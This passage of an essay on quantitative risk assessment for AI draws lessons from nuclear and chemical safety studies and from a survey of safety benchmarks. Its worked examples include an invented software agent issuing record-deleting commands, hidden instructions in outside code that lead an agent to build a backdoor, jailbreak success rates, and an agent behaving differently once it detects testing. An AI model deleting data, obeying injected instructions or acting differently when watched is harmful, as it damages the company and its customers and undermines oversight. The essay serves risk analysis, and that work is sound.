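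There is little direct evidence that STPA finds more than other methods when applied to AI. Mylius concluded that it can reveal causes that unstructured methods may miss, but he compared it with a sketch of a safety argument that its writers had not meant to be exhaustive. He also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The most encouraging result he cites is from a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. The engineers judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although the importance of a defect is easier to see after an incident than before one. Wisakanto and colleagues devised a different method, aspect-oriented hazard analysis, specifically for AI. It starts from a taxonomy of an AI system's features.

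### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues' survey shows what a large set of existing tests covers. They searched a preprint server and major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "red teaming". From these, they kept papers in English that introduced a safety benchmark, defining safety broadly as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

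Two team members first coded ten items separately and compared their answers to agree on what each label meant. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks. One person coded each benchmark, another checked the result, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. This is less reliable than having two people code every benchmark independently, because a checker who has seen a label may be inclined to accept it.

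The team placed each benchmark in one class of the awareness-understanding matrix.

| Class | Benchmarks | Share of the 210 | Typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | Fixed prompts for toxic language, bias or familiar jailbreaks |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | Automated searches for new jailbreaks |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | Problems studied in other fields, such as distribution shift |
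| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | Open-ended searches for new behaviour, or groups of interacting agents |

These are shares of benchmarks, not of risks. The 170 benchmarks in the top row might cover 170 different dangers, or they might all test for toxic language. The shares also give equal weight to a benchmark that every large developer uses and one that nobody has run since it was published.

Designers stated which risks their benchmark did not cover for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%), so users of the other 138 have to work out the gaps themselves. The survey's main text confusingly refers to risks that benchmarks "uncover", but according to an appendix, the coders were looking for risks "not covered".

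The tests also leave out many kinds of scenario. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model answers a single question in isolation, and 186 (89%) use a fixed set of data. A model could do well on all of these and still fail when a user argues with it for an hour or tries a new kind of attack.

Judging coverage by harm is harder still, because 166 of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and the designers gave a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard, in just 14 of those. For the other 22, they relied on their own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. In a benchmark without severity levels, a rude reply and instructions for making a weapon can each count as one failure. Yu and colleagues give worked examples of how an analyst might add the missing information about frequency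 and harm.

Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as indicative. The large differences are reliable enough, since even if 20 of the 170 known knowns belonged elsewhere, the class would still contain 71% of the benchmarks. The counts for the small classes are much less reliable. One of the two benchmarks for unknown unknowns is the work by Perez and colleagues that found sycophancy, a risk Cotra had already suggested, and moving it to another class would halve the count.

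The survey's findings also apply more to benchmarks than to safety testing in general. Benchmarks normally have fixed test items, so unsurprisingly most of them test for failures that their designers had in mind. Developers also pay people to attack their models and look for new failures, but that work often produces no benchmark for a survey to include. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may doubt whether benchmarks should try to capture unknowns, but argue that this is essential because undiscovered failures can do real harm. That is a good reason to search for such failures, but less clearly a reason to use benchmarks for the search.

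The team used a test called *saturation* to decide how many benchmarks to include. They coded the benchmarks in batches and looked for new patterns in how benchmarks specify risks, choose measures and justify them. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of ten to 15 revealed no new patterns, and the team continued to 210 to make sure.

This shows that the coders had stopped finding new patterns, but some could remain. Suppose 1% of all safety benchmarks use a method the coders had not yet seen. If they picked 50 more benchmarks at random, the chance of missing that method every time would be 0.99^50, or about 60%. Checking 50 extra benchmarks is therefore a good way to find common patterns but can easily miss rare ones. Statistical methods can estimate unseen failures, but they need a record of how often each failure turned up. A further limit is that Yu and colleagues were testing whether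 they had seen the main ways of designing a benchmark, and a complete list of those would not be a complete list of risks.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

More direct evidence comes from the chemical industry, where a European project had seven teams assess the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff.

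The teams used three broad approaches to find hazards. Some started from an accident and worked backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Others started from individual devices and considered what would happen if each one failed or if a pressure or temperature left its normal range. Others divided the plant into areas and went through checklists of possible leaks. The teams generally combined approaches, so the exercise can't show which one finds the most hazards.

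The teams' lists of scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. Lauridsen and colleagues thought that differences in completeness could be described but not measured, so they did not quantify the overlap between the lists.

This is encouraging for hazard identification, but two things limit how far it applies to AI. The comparison could not reveal a scenario that all seven teams missed. An ammonia store is also a fairly easy case, because nearly every serious accident there involves ammonia escaping from a tank, a pipe or a loading arm. Assessors of a general-purpose AI model have no similar shared feature to guide their search.

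The teams agreed much less about likelihood. Six of them estimated how often each of eleven common events would occur. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, first when the teams worked from their own assumptions and then after they had agreed on some basic facts.

| Event | Own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank ruptures | 20,000 times | 6 times |
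| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 times | 44 times |
| A truck's unloading arm ruptures or comes loose | 25,000 times | 14,000 times |
| A truck's tank ruptures catastrophically | 150 times | 3,100 times |

Some of the original disagreement was trivial. For the 10-inch pipe, one team had considered a 10-metre length and others about 900 metres, and some had assumed that the pipe was always in use while others had not. Once the teams agreed on such matters, the highest estimate was at most 100 times the lowest for seven of the eleven events. The remaining spread came largely from differences in judgement, such as which database of past failures to use and which figures to take from it.

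Lauridsen and colleagues treat the unloading arm as the only exception, although their figures show that estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart. For the arm, one team had split the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Data existed only for the first. The team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total.

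Lauridsen and colleagues call that estimate exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, but ammonia can escape in all four ways, and a team that leaves some of them out will get a lower estimate partly because its list is shorter. Someone who saw only the final estimates could not tell whether the teams disagreed about how often things fail or about which failures to include.

The six teams did largely agree on which events were most and least likely. They all put the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely in the first round, while the seventh team put it among the most likely. That team had counted how many independent failures would have to coincide. It had not estimated frequencies or considered how probable each failure was.

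These differences would matter to people living nearby. Five teams produced results that could be compared for the area where a resident's yearly risk of dying from an accident at the plant was at least one in 100,000. Their estimates of the area's average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

AI developers could run a similar exercise by giving several teams the same system and comparing their lists before anyone estimated a probability. If one team found an important scenario that another had missed, the second team's list would be incomplete, but even matching lists might share a gap. Mylius proposes a smaller trial, in which one or two people at an AI company apply STPA to a single threat model. The company would then compare the results with the hazards it already knew about, and record the number and severity of any new scenarios and the cost of the work.

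## Turning scenarios and test results into probabilities and severities

Once assessors have a list of scenarios, they must estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The worst scenarios are the hardest to estimate because most of them have never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had this problem with meltdowns in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). American commercial reactors had by then operated for a combined total of about 200 years without one. If one reactor in 50 melted down each year, the chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time would have been only 2%. But the chance would have been 82% at a rate of one in 1,000 and 99% at a rate of one in 20,000, so the record could not show which of those two rates was closer to the truth. The engineers instead divided a meltdown into smaller events, such as a pump failing to start, that had happened often enough for someone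 to count.

### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with one thing going wrong and shows what could happen next. It splits wherever a safeguard could work or fail, and each path through it is a scenario. According to the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, the engineers adapted the idea from decision trees used by business analysts. For a burst cooling pipe, they asked whether the reactor would shut down, whether emergency cooling would reach the core, and whether other systems would remove heat and radioactive material from the containment building.

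The same method works for an invented company that lets an AI agent maintain its software. About once a year, the agent issues a command that would delete live customer records. An engineer has to approve such commands, but misses the danger one time in four. If the command runs, the company tries to restore the records from a backup, which fails one time in five. The tree has three paths:

- The engineer stops the command: 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 times a year, with no loss.
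- The engineer misses it and the backup works: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 times a year, with a day's outage.
- The engineer misses it and the backup fails: 1 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 times a year, with the records gone for good.

The analyst could estimate the backup's failure rate with a *fault tree*, which starts from a failure and traces it back to its possible causes. Suppose the backup is useless if the copy is damaged (a 5% chance) or if the agent's command also deleted the copy (a 15% chance). Either cause is enough, so the analyst joins them with an "or" and adds the chances to get 20%, assuming that both never happen together. If the company kept two backups, both would have to fail for it to lose the records, so the analyst would join those failures with an "and" and multiply their chances to get 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

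Fault trees let the NRC estimate how often a whole safety system would fail, even though nobody had a record of such a failure. The engineers needed only the failure rates of parts such as pumps, pipes and valves, and the rates at which operators and maintenance staff made mistakes.

The 4% is correct only if the two backups fail independently. If the agent can reach both, one command may delete both, and the chance of losing everything is at least 15%. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and it could easily occur in AI systems. If the company replaced its engineer with a second copy of the agent, and one copy wrongly classified a command as harmless, the other probably would too. Multiplying their error rates would make the check seem much safer than it was.

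Trees of this kind also treat every safeguard as either working or failing. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) pointed out that real valves sometimes just leak, and that fires vary in size and in how soon people put them out. The company's engineer might similarly notice half of the problem and approve a less harmful version of the command. An analyst can add branches for such cases, but each one needs its own probability.

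### From frequencies to a yearly loss

The company also worries that an attacker could hide instructions in outside code that the agent uses. The agent would follow them and build a secret way into the company's systems, which the attacker would use to steal customers' payment details. The analyst expects this once in 100 years. With the two harmful paths from the event tree, that gives three scenarios.

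| Scenario | Frequency per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Frequency of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted records, restored after a day's outage | 0.2 | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | 0.26 |
| Deleted records, no working backup | 0.05 | $4 million | $0.2 million | 0.06 |
| Theft of payment details | 0.01 | $30 million | $0.3 million | 0.01 |

The expected loss is $0.6 million a year, and half of it comes from the rarest scenario. The company could easily miss this if it relied on its own experience. In ten years, it would expect about two outages but have a 90% chance of seeing no theft.

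The loss in any single year will also differ from the average. The company would lose nothing in about 77% of years and $4 million or more in about one year in 17.

The table also helps the company compare safeguards. If the company moved the backup out of the agent's reach, the backup would fail 5% of the time instead of 20%. Permanent losses of records would fall from 0.05 to 0.0125 a year, and outages would rise slightly because the company could restore the records after more of the deletions. The expected loss would fall by about $130,000 a year, so the change is worth making if it costs less than that. The change would do nothing about the theft, which needs a different safeguard.

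Giving each scenario a single loss is a simplification. The NRC calculated the health effects of a meltdown for 140,000 combinations of the amount of radioactive material released, the weather and the number of people exposed. The most likely result was less than one death and less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. The worst was 3,300 deaths soon after the accident, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year.

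Severity also depends on which harms are counted. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the study's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over the following few decades. The charts that compared nuclear accidents with fires and plane crashes counted only early deaths, because the engineers had no comparable long-term figures for the other accidents, so the charts left out most of the harm from nuclear accidents. Likewise, the $30 million in the software example covers only the company's loss and leaves out whatever its customers lose when someone uses their payment details.

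### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

Every number in the software example is an estimate, so the analyst should also report how far off the result could be. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident that the frequency of dangerous commands is right to within a factor of three, the engineer's error rate to within a factor of two, and the backup's failure rate to within a factor of three. If all three were at the top of their ranges, the company would permanently lose records 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 times as often as the table shows. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because some estimates will probably be too high and others too low.

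Analysts usually deal with this by *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show the spread of results. If the errors are independent and each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor, 90% of the results lie within a factor of about 5.5 of the original 0.05, or between about 0.009 and 0.27 a year. If one optimistic engineer supplied all three estimates, the errors would tend to be in the same direction and the range would be wider.

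The spread also raises the mean to about 0.085, while the median is still 0.05, because the high values lie much further above the median than the low values lie below it. An analyst needs the mean to calculate the expected loss. In a *lognormal* distribution like this one, the gap between the mean and the median grows with uncertainty, so an analyst who is too confident about an estimate may also understate the expected loss.

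### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The people who commissioned the Reactor Safety Study knew the method was untested at this scale. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an adviser named Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier attempts to calculate accident probabilities had produced wildly inconsistent results, and the NRC admitted that such methods had often given failure rates too small to believe.

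Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. His team estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They considered their probabilities uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, which for meltdowns would mean a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000.

After two years of criticism, the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the study's error bounds were in general "greatly understated" and that a factor of five was too small, but they did not offer a better number. They also could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, because the study contained errors in both directions. For example, the study team had probably underestimated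 common-cause failures, but it had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

The reviewers' clearest example was the team's estimate of the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the failures were independent, the probability would be one in a trillion. The team also considered a case in which all three rods failed on 1% of the occasions when one did, which gave one in a million. They took the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product), which was one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been about one in two million, 500 times higher.

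Nobody had shown that the truth lay midway between the two cases on either scale. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote. They thought the team should have given a range and carried it through the rest of the calculation. Using a single figure hid the uncertainty about the rods from readers of the final result.

Some evidence on whether shutdown systems fail came from a reactor of American design in Germany, where operators running a test found the shutdown system out of order. NRC staff counted no other such case in 659 reactor-years. Their figures implied about six failures for every 100,000 times a reactor needed to shut down, four to five times the study's estimate. The staff's figures were based on an observed failure, though only one.

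Rasmussen's team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100. One of the two had an automatic pump control that made meltdown after a failed shutdown ten times less likely, but many of the other reactors lacked it. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by testing a model with one company's safeguards and applying the result to every company that uses the model.

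Lewis and colleagues thought the team's use of expert opinion was necessary. They compared it to racetrack odds, which match the results of races remarkably well over time. But people who set odds see the results of thousands of races. The reviewers were more worried about events nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's main pressure vessel bursting. Many of the worst AI scenarios are also events nobody has experienced.

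The NRC had conceded that nobody could prove the study included every important accident, but thought it unlikely that a missing one would change the overall risk much. This was partly because a large release of radioactive material could happen only if the fuel melted, which narrowed the search. Some reviewers concluded that accidents missing from the study would multiply its estimate of the risk by a small factor at most, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. The group was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study had concluded. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up so many known and unknown accidents and be confident that the total was far below the limit set by experience.

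People in the industry disputed parts of the verdict. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, the Electric Power Research Institute had concluded that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, which would make reactors safer than the study suggested. But it also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, which supported Lewis on uncertainty.

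In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part that most people had read. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Thomas Wellock explains in *The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history, that the accident rescued the method because the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to this one. The accident also fit the advice of Lewis and colleagues, who thought the study was more useful for showing which accidents mattered most than for its absolute probabilities. They had complained that the NRC was not paying enough attention to small leaks and human error.

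### Why a benchmark failure rate is not a probability of harm

AI developers have few component failure rates but many benchmark scores. A score can supply the probability of one branch of an event tree, such as the chance that a model answers a dangerous request once someone has made it. Touzet and colleagues likewise describe scores on capability tests as inputs to a risk model, not its output. To turn a failure rate into a risk estimate, the analyst also needs the *exposure* (how often the situation arises) and the severity of the consequences.

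Yu and colleagues recommend that developers call a benchmark result an "observed frequency" and reserve "probability" for estimates that take real use into account. They work through three examples of such estimates, using rough figures where better ones do not exist.

The simplest example adds only exposure. Yu and colleagues took the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, on the benchmark AIR 2024. They then used WildChat, a collection of about a million logged requests to ChatGPT, to see how common each kind of request was. Their formula is:

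frequency of unrefused requests = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

For sexual content this gives 0.194 × 0.0593 = 0.0115, and for violence and extremism 0.152 × 0.0079 = 0.0012.

| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
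| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. The model is too old for the figures to describe current models, but they show the effect of exposure well. The two refusal rates differ by only about four percentage points, yet users would get nearly ten times as many unrefused replies about sex as about violence, because they ask about sex much more often.

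Exposure can also change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models, but this holds only within a single category. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of requests on the whole benchmark, and the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 70.9%. If we add up the four categories in the table, Opus would fail to refuse about 2.0% of all real requests, and Llama about 1.4%. Llama's share is lower because it refused more of the sexual requests, which make up most of the total.

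The formula assumes that real requests in a category are about as easy to refuse as the benchmark's. They may not be, because benchmark writers tend to choose clearly harmful requests, and many real ones may be milder. AIR 2024 has a middle score for ambiguous replies, which don't count as refusals, so some of the "unrefused" requests did not get a harmful answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may also differ from other people.

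Even a perfect count of harmful replies would not measure their severity. Unrefused requests about sex are roughly 1,000 times as common in the table as those about self-harm. A developer that judges a bad reply about self-harm to be more than 1,000 times as harmful as one about sex should still consider self-harm the larger risk.

### From a failure rate to a sum of money

Yu and colleagues add severity in their second example, which estimates what a company might pay each year because its chatbot infringes copyright. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each make ten requests. Multiplying their figures gives the following results.

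| Step | Figure used | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the platform | 1,000 users × 10 a day | 3.65 million |
| The request is a jailbreak | 1% | 36,500 |
| The model complies | 0.6% | 219 |
| The copyright holder takes legal action | 0.2% | 0.44 |
| Damages per case | $31,591 | about $13,800 |

The 0.6% is the rate at which copyright jailbreaks in the HarmBench benchmark succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo, another old model. Yu and colleagues round each figure to a power or half-power of ten, and get about $10,000. A failure rate that looks negligible can therefore cost money once enough people use the system. With a million daily users instead of 1,000, the estimate would be 1,000 times higher.

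Using $31,591 for the damages is a mistake if the aim is to estimate an expected cost. Yu and colleagues converted 202 awards from American copyright cases to logarithms and used the centre of the result. This gives a typical award, but the expected cost depends on the mean, which a few very large awards can raise greatly. In their figures, an award two standard deviations above the centre is about $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the mean is about 13 times the centre, or roughly $400,000. The expected cost then rises from about $13,800 to nearly $180,000 a year. Averaging the 202 awards directly would avoid assuming a particular distribution.

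This is a larger version of the gap between median and mean in the software example. Some readers of the Reactor Safety Study made a related mistake when they read its medians as means and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did.

Other steps may be wrong by as much or more. Yu and colleagues had no figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so they counted all of them. If the true share were 1%, the $13,800 would fall to $138. But they also left out people who ask for protected text without a jailbreak, and they don't know how many there are.

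The 0.2% for legal action comes from dividing the 3,944 copyright cases filed in American federal courts in a year by about two million requests to remove material from the internet. But a copyright holder can find a film on a public website much more easily than a passage in someone's private conversation with a chatbot. Multiplying a rate per reply by an average award also cannot account for the possibility that a company could face one large case over thousands of replies.

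Yu and colleagues describe the estimate as an illustration and encourage companies to put in their own figures. Listing the steps is useful because critics can dispute specific figures, such as the 0.2% or the $31,591. Anyone who judges the risk from a benchmark score of 0.6% is also making assumptions about all the other steps, but those assumptions are unstated and so harder to dispute.

### The same failure rate with different exposure

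The third example concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. Yu and colleagues wrote test conversations in which a teenager reveals a problem directly, hints at it, presents it as role-play or discloses it gradually. Another AI model scored the chatbots' replies on a scale designed to assess therapists who work with young people. The scale has five parts, one of which rates how well the therapist builds a relationship with the patient.

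The researchers combined these scores with estimates of exposure and severity. For exposure, they multiplied the number of teenagers who have used AI for mental-health advice, about 5.4 million, by an assumed number of conversations a month, each platform's share of teenage users and the prevalence of the problem. For severity, they used a four-level clinical scale, which experts converted to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. To calculate the "burden", they multiplied severity by the shortfall in the reply's quality, averaged the results, and multiplied that average by the number of conversations.

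These are the results for conversations about suicide attempts that caused an injury.

| Model | Platform share | Replies rated below "Good" | Monthly interactions | Burden | Relative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 14 |
| gemini-3.6-flash (Google) | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 7 |
| claude-sonnet-5 (Anthropic) | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 1 |

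The OpenAI and Anthropic models have the same rate of inadequate replies, but the OpenAI model's estimated burden is 14 times as large, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Platform share alone would make it about 20 times as large (59 divided by 3), so the OpenAI model must have done somewhat better on the weighted scores. Per conversation, the Anthropic model's burden was about 40% higher.

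The right comparison depends on the decision. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child should look at the burden per conversation, while a health agency deciding which company to contact first has more reason to look at the total burden.

The Gemini row contains an error, because its 10% platform share doesn't match its 14,000 monthly interactions. For the other two models, monthly interactions are proportional to the platform share multiplied by the rate of replies below "Good", which suggests that the column counts only inadequate replies. If so, 14,000 interactions would require a share of about 23%. A 10% share would give only about 6,100 interactions and a relative burden of about 3 instead of 7. If the column counted all conversations about the problem, 14,000 would imply a share of about 18%, which doesn't match 10% either. The order of the three models is the same in each case.

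The inputs may also be inaccurate. The share of teenagers who use a platform may differ from its share of conversations about mental health. The prevalence figures come from a survey of young people's behaviour, and teenagers who have attempted suicide may talk to chatbots about it much more or much less often than the survey suggests. The model that scored the replies agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Some disagreements may have been too small to move a reply across the "Good" line, but even a few that did could noticeably change a rate of 12.5%.

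Yu and colleagues say that the burden does not measure how many teenagers suffered harm. A teenager may get a poor reply and then talk to a parent, or get a good one and still come to harm. Estimating actual injuries would also require the probability that a poor reply changes what happens next, which the example does not give.

Yu and colleagues also discuss a broader objection from the researcher Roel Dobbe, who argues that PRA may not suit AI because failures come from complicated interactions between people and technology, not just from random component failures. They reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use PRA estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. Lewis's review supports that use, but the copyright example shows that even the order of magnitude can be wrong when one step is a guess.

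Comparisons can be more reliable than totals when both totals depend on the same guess. In the mental-health example, the estimates use the same number of teenagers, conversations per month and prevalence of suicide attempts for every model. If the true number of teenagers were half of 5.4 million, both burdens would halve and the 14-fold ratio would not change. The ratio would change if the models' users behaved differently. If teenagers who use Claude were twice as likely as those who use ChatGPT to discuss a suicide attempt, the difference would be sevenfold.

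## The probability of harms that are not on the list

The totals in the software example cover only the scenarios that the analyst thought of. Critics distrusted the Reactor Safety Study because its list of accidents could also be incomplete, however carefully it analyzed the ones listed. Kaplan and Garrick offered two replies to this criticism.

Their first reply was that the objection applies equally to the alternatives to reactors, so it cannot count against reactors in particular. This does not seem to follow, because one option's list of harms can be missing far more than another's. A company choosing between an AI agent and human engineers has decades of experience with human mistakes and only a few years with agents, so it should probably expect more surprises from the agent.

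Kaplan and Garrick's second reply was the extra row for all other scenarios, or *catch-all category*, which makes the list logically complete. They admitted that it looks like a trick, but they thought it turned an emotional argument into an ordinary question about a probability, which an analyst could answer from evidence.

The three listed scenarios in the software example have an expected loss of $0.6 million a year. Suppose the analyst adds a catch-all row with a frequency of 0.02 a year and a loss of $50 million. That row adds $1 million, bringing the total to $1.6 million, more than 60% of which comes from events that nobody has described. If the frequency were 0.002, the total would be $0.7 million, and if it were 0.2, $10.6 million.

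Some decisions don't depend on the catch-all row. For example, moving the backup out of the agent's reach saves about $130,000 a year whatever that row contains. But if the agent saves the company $1 million a year in wages, whether to use it at all depends on the row.

The catch-all row is also hard to interpret. The analyst must assign it a single loss, although it covers both trivial and ruinous events, and which events it covers depends on what the rest of the table lists. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) point out in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods of listing scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. Two analysts who both write "0.02" in the catch-all row may therefore be estimating the probability of different sets of harms.

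### Why the catch-all row always shows zero

Kaplan and Garrick proposed to estimate the row's frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence. The analyst starts with several possible frequencies, gives each a weight, and multiplies each weight by the chance of the actual record if that frequency were true. For unlisted scenarios, the record is always that none has happened. If the true frequency is φ a year, the chance of no events in T years is e^(−φT).

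Suppose 20 companies have each used a similar agent for a year, which gives 20 years of experience. Suppose also that the analyst starts with equal weights on three frequencies.

| Possible frequency | Weight before | Chance of no events in 20 years | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 33% | 13.5% | 7% |
| Once in 100 years | 33% | 81.9% | 42% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 33% | 98.0% | 51% |

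The average frequency falls from 0.037 to 0.012 a year. With a loss of $50 million, the row adds about $0.6 million. But a more worried analyst, who began with 80% on the highest frequency and 10% on each of the others, would end with an average of 0.041, and the row would add about $2 million. Twenty years without an event is too little evidence to bring the two estimates close together.

Kaplan and Garrick explain that the count for the catch-all row must be zero, because any unlisted scenario that had occurred would by now have its own row. Suppose the 20 companies had suffered three disasters that nobody expected. The analyst would add three rows, and the catch-all row would still show no events in 20 years, just as it would if there had been no surprises. The zero is therefore weak evidence of how often surprises happen. An analyst would learn more by counting the events that were missing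 from the list when they occurred.

### Testing without a failure

A test avoids this problem if the testers decide beforehand how many trials to run and what counts as a failure. Zero failures is then a real result, because the trials could have produced failures.

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is three in 10,000. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a year, this bound corresponds to about 300 failures a year. To lower that number to three, the company would need a million tests without a failure.

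The 300 is an upper limit, and the likely number may be much smaller. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits out of caution may backfire when they feed into a later decision. For example, a company's old agent might fail on 0.1% of tasks, while a new one has no failures in 2,000 tests. If the company treats the new agent's upper limit of 0.15% as an estimate of its failure rate, it will keep the old agent, although the new one has done better so far. Winkler and colleagues recommend that analysts use everything they know to set the starting weights, and call this being "candid" rather than "conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism builds up when an analyst combines several of these limits, since the rates are unlikely to all be as bad as their limits.

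The main difficulty in assessing the most dangerous failures is the amount of testing needed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that critical equipment in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system met the requirement, which would take one computer about 340,000 years.

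Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers tried to correct each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so developers then have to look for rarer ones. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of running time. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and developers can only be confident that it hasn't after running the program for a long time again. AI developers have a similar problem when they retrain a model to remove one failure, because the training may change other behaviour and make earlier trials less relevant.

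Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as if it had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny this and say the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. With enough trials, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the procedure for judging results can recognise a wrong one.

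That last doubt is especially serious for unlisted harms. A test can catch a failure nobody had predicted, such as an agent deleting a file for no apparent reason, but only if someone or something recognises it as a failure. If the agent finishes its task but leaves a weak password in the code, a test that checks only whether the task was finished will record a success. The bound also doesn't apply to conditions unlike the test. Customers may give the agent different tasks, and an agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently afterwards.

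### Counting types of failure seen only once

A company can use its record of failures to estimate how many types of failure it has not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method, and Good published it in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing (2025)* describes it as a standard tool, most useful for rare items.

Suppose the company has recorded 2,000 failures of its agent and sorted them into types, 12 of which have occurred exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12 divided by 2,000, or 0.6%. To see why, imagine removing one failure at random from the record and treating it as the next one. It would look new only if it was the only failure of its type, which is true of 12 of the 2,000 failures.

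*Forking (2026)*, a study of overfitting in language models, sets out the algebra. A type with probability p is absent from N independent failures with probability (1 − p)^N. The expected chance that the next failure is of an unseen type is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)^N over all types. In a record of N + 1 failures, the expected number of types that appear exactly once is N + 1 times the same sum. Dividing that expected number by N + 1 gives the chance of an unseen type without requiring the total number of types.

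This makes the method attractive for a catch-all category, because it uses past surprises as evidence. But the estimate may be inaccurate even when its assumptions hold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)*, which uses the method to analyse errors about arbitrary facts, quotes a guarantee for independent samples. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than:

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

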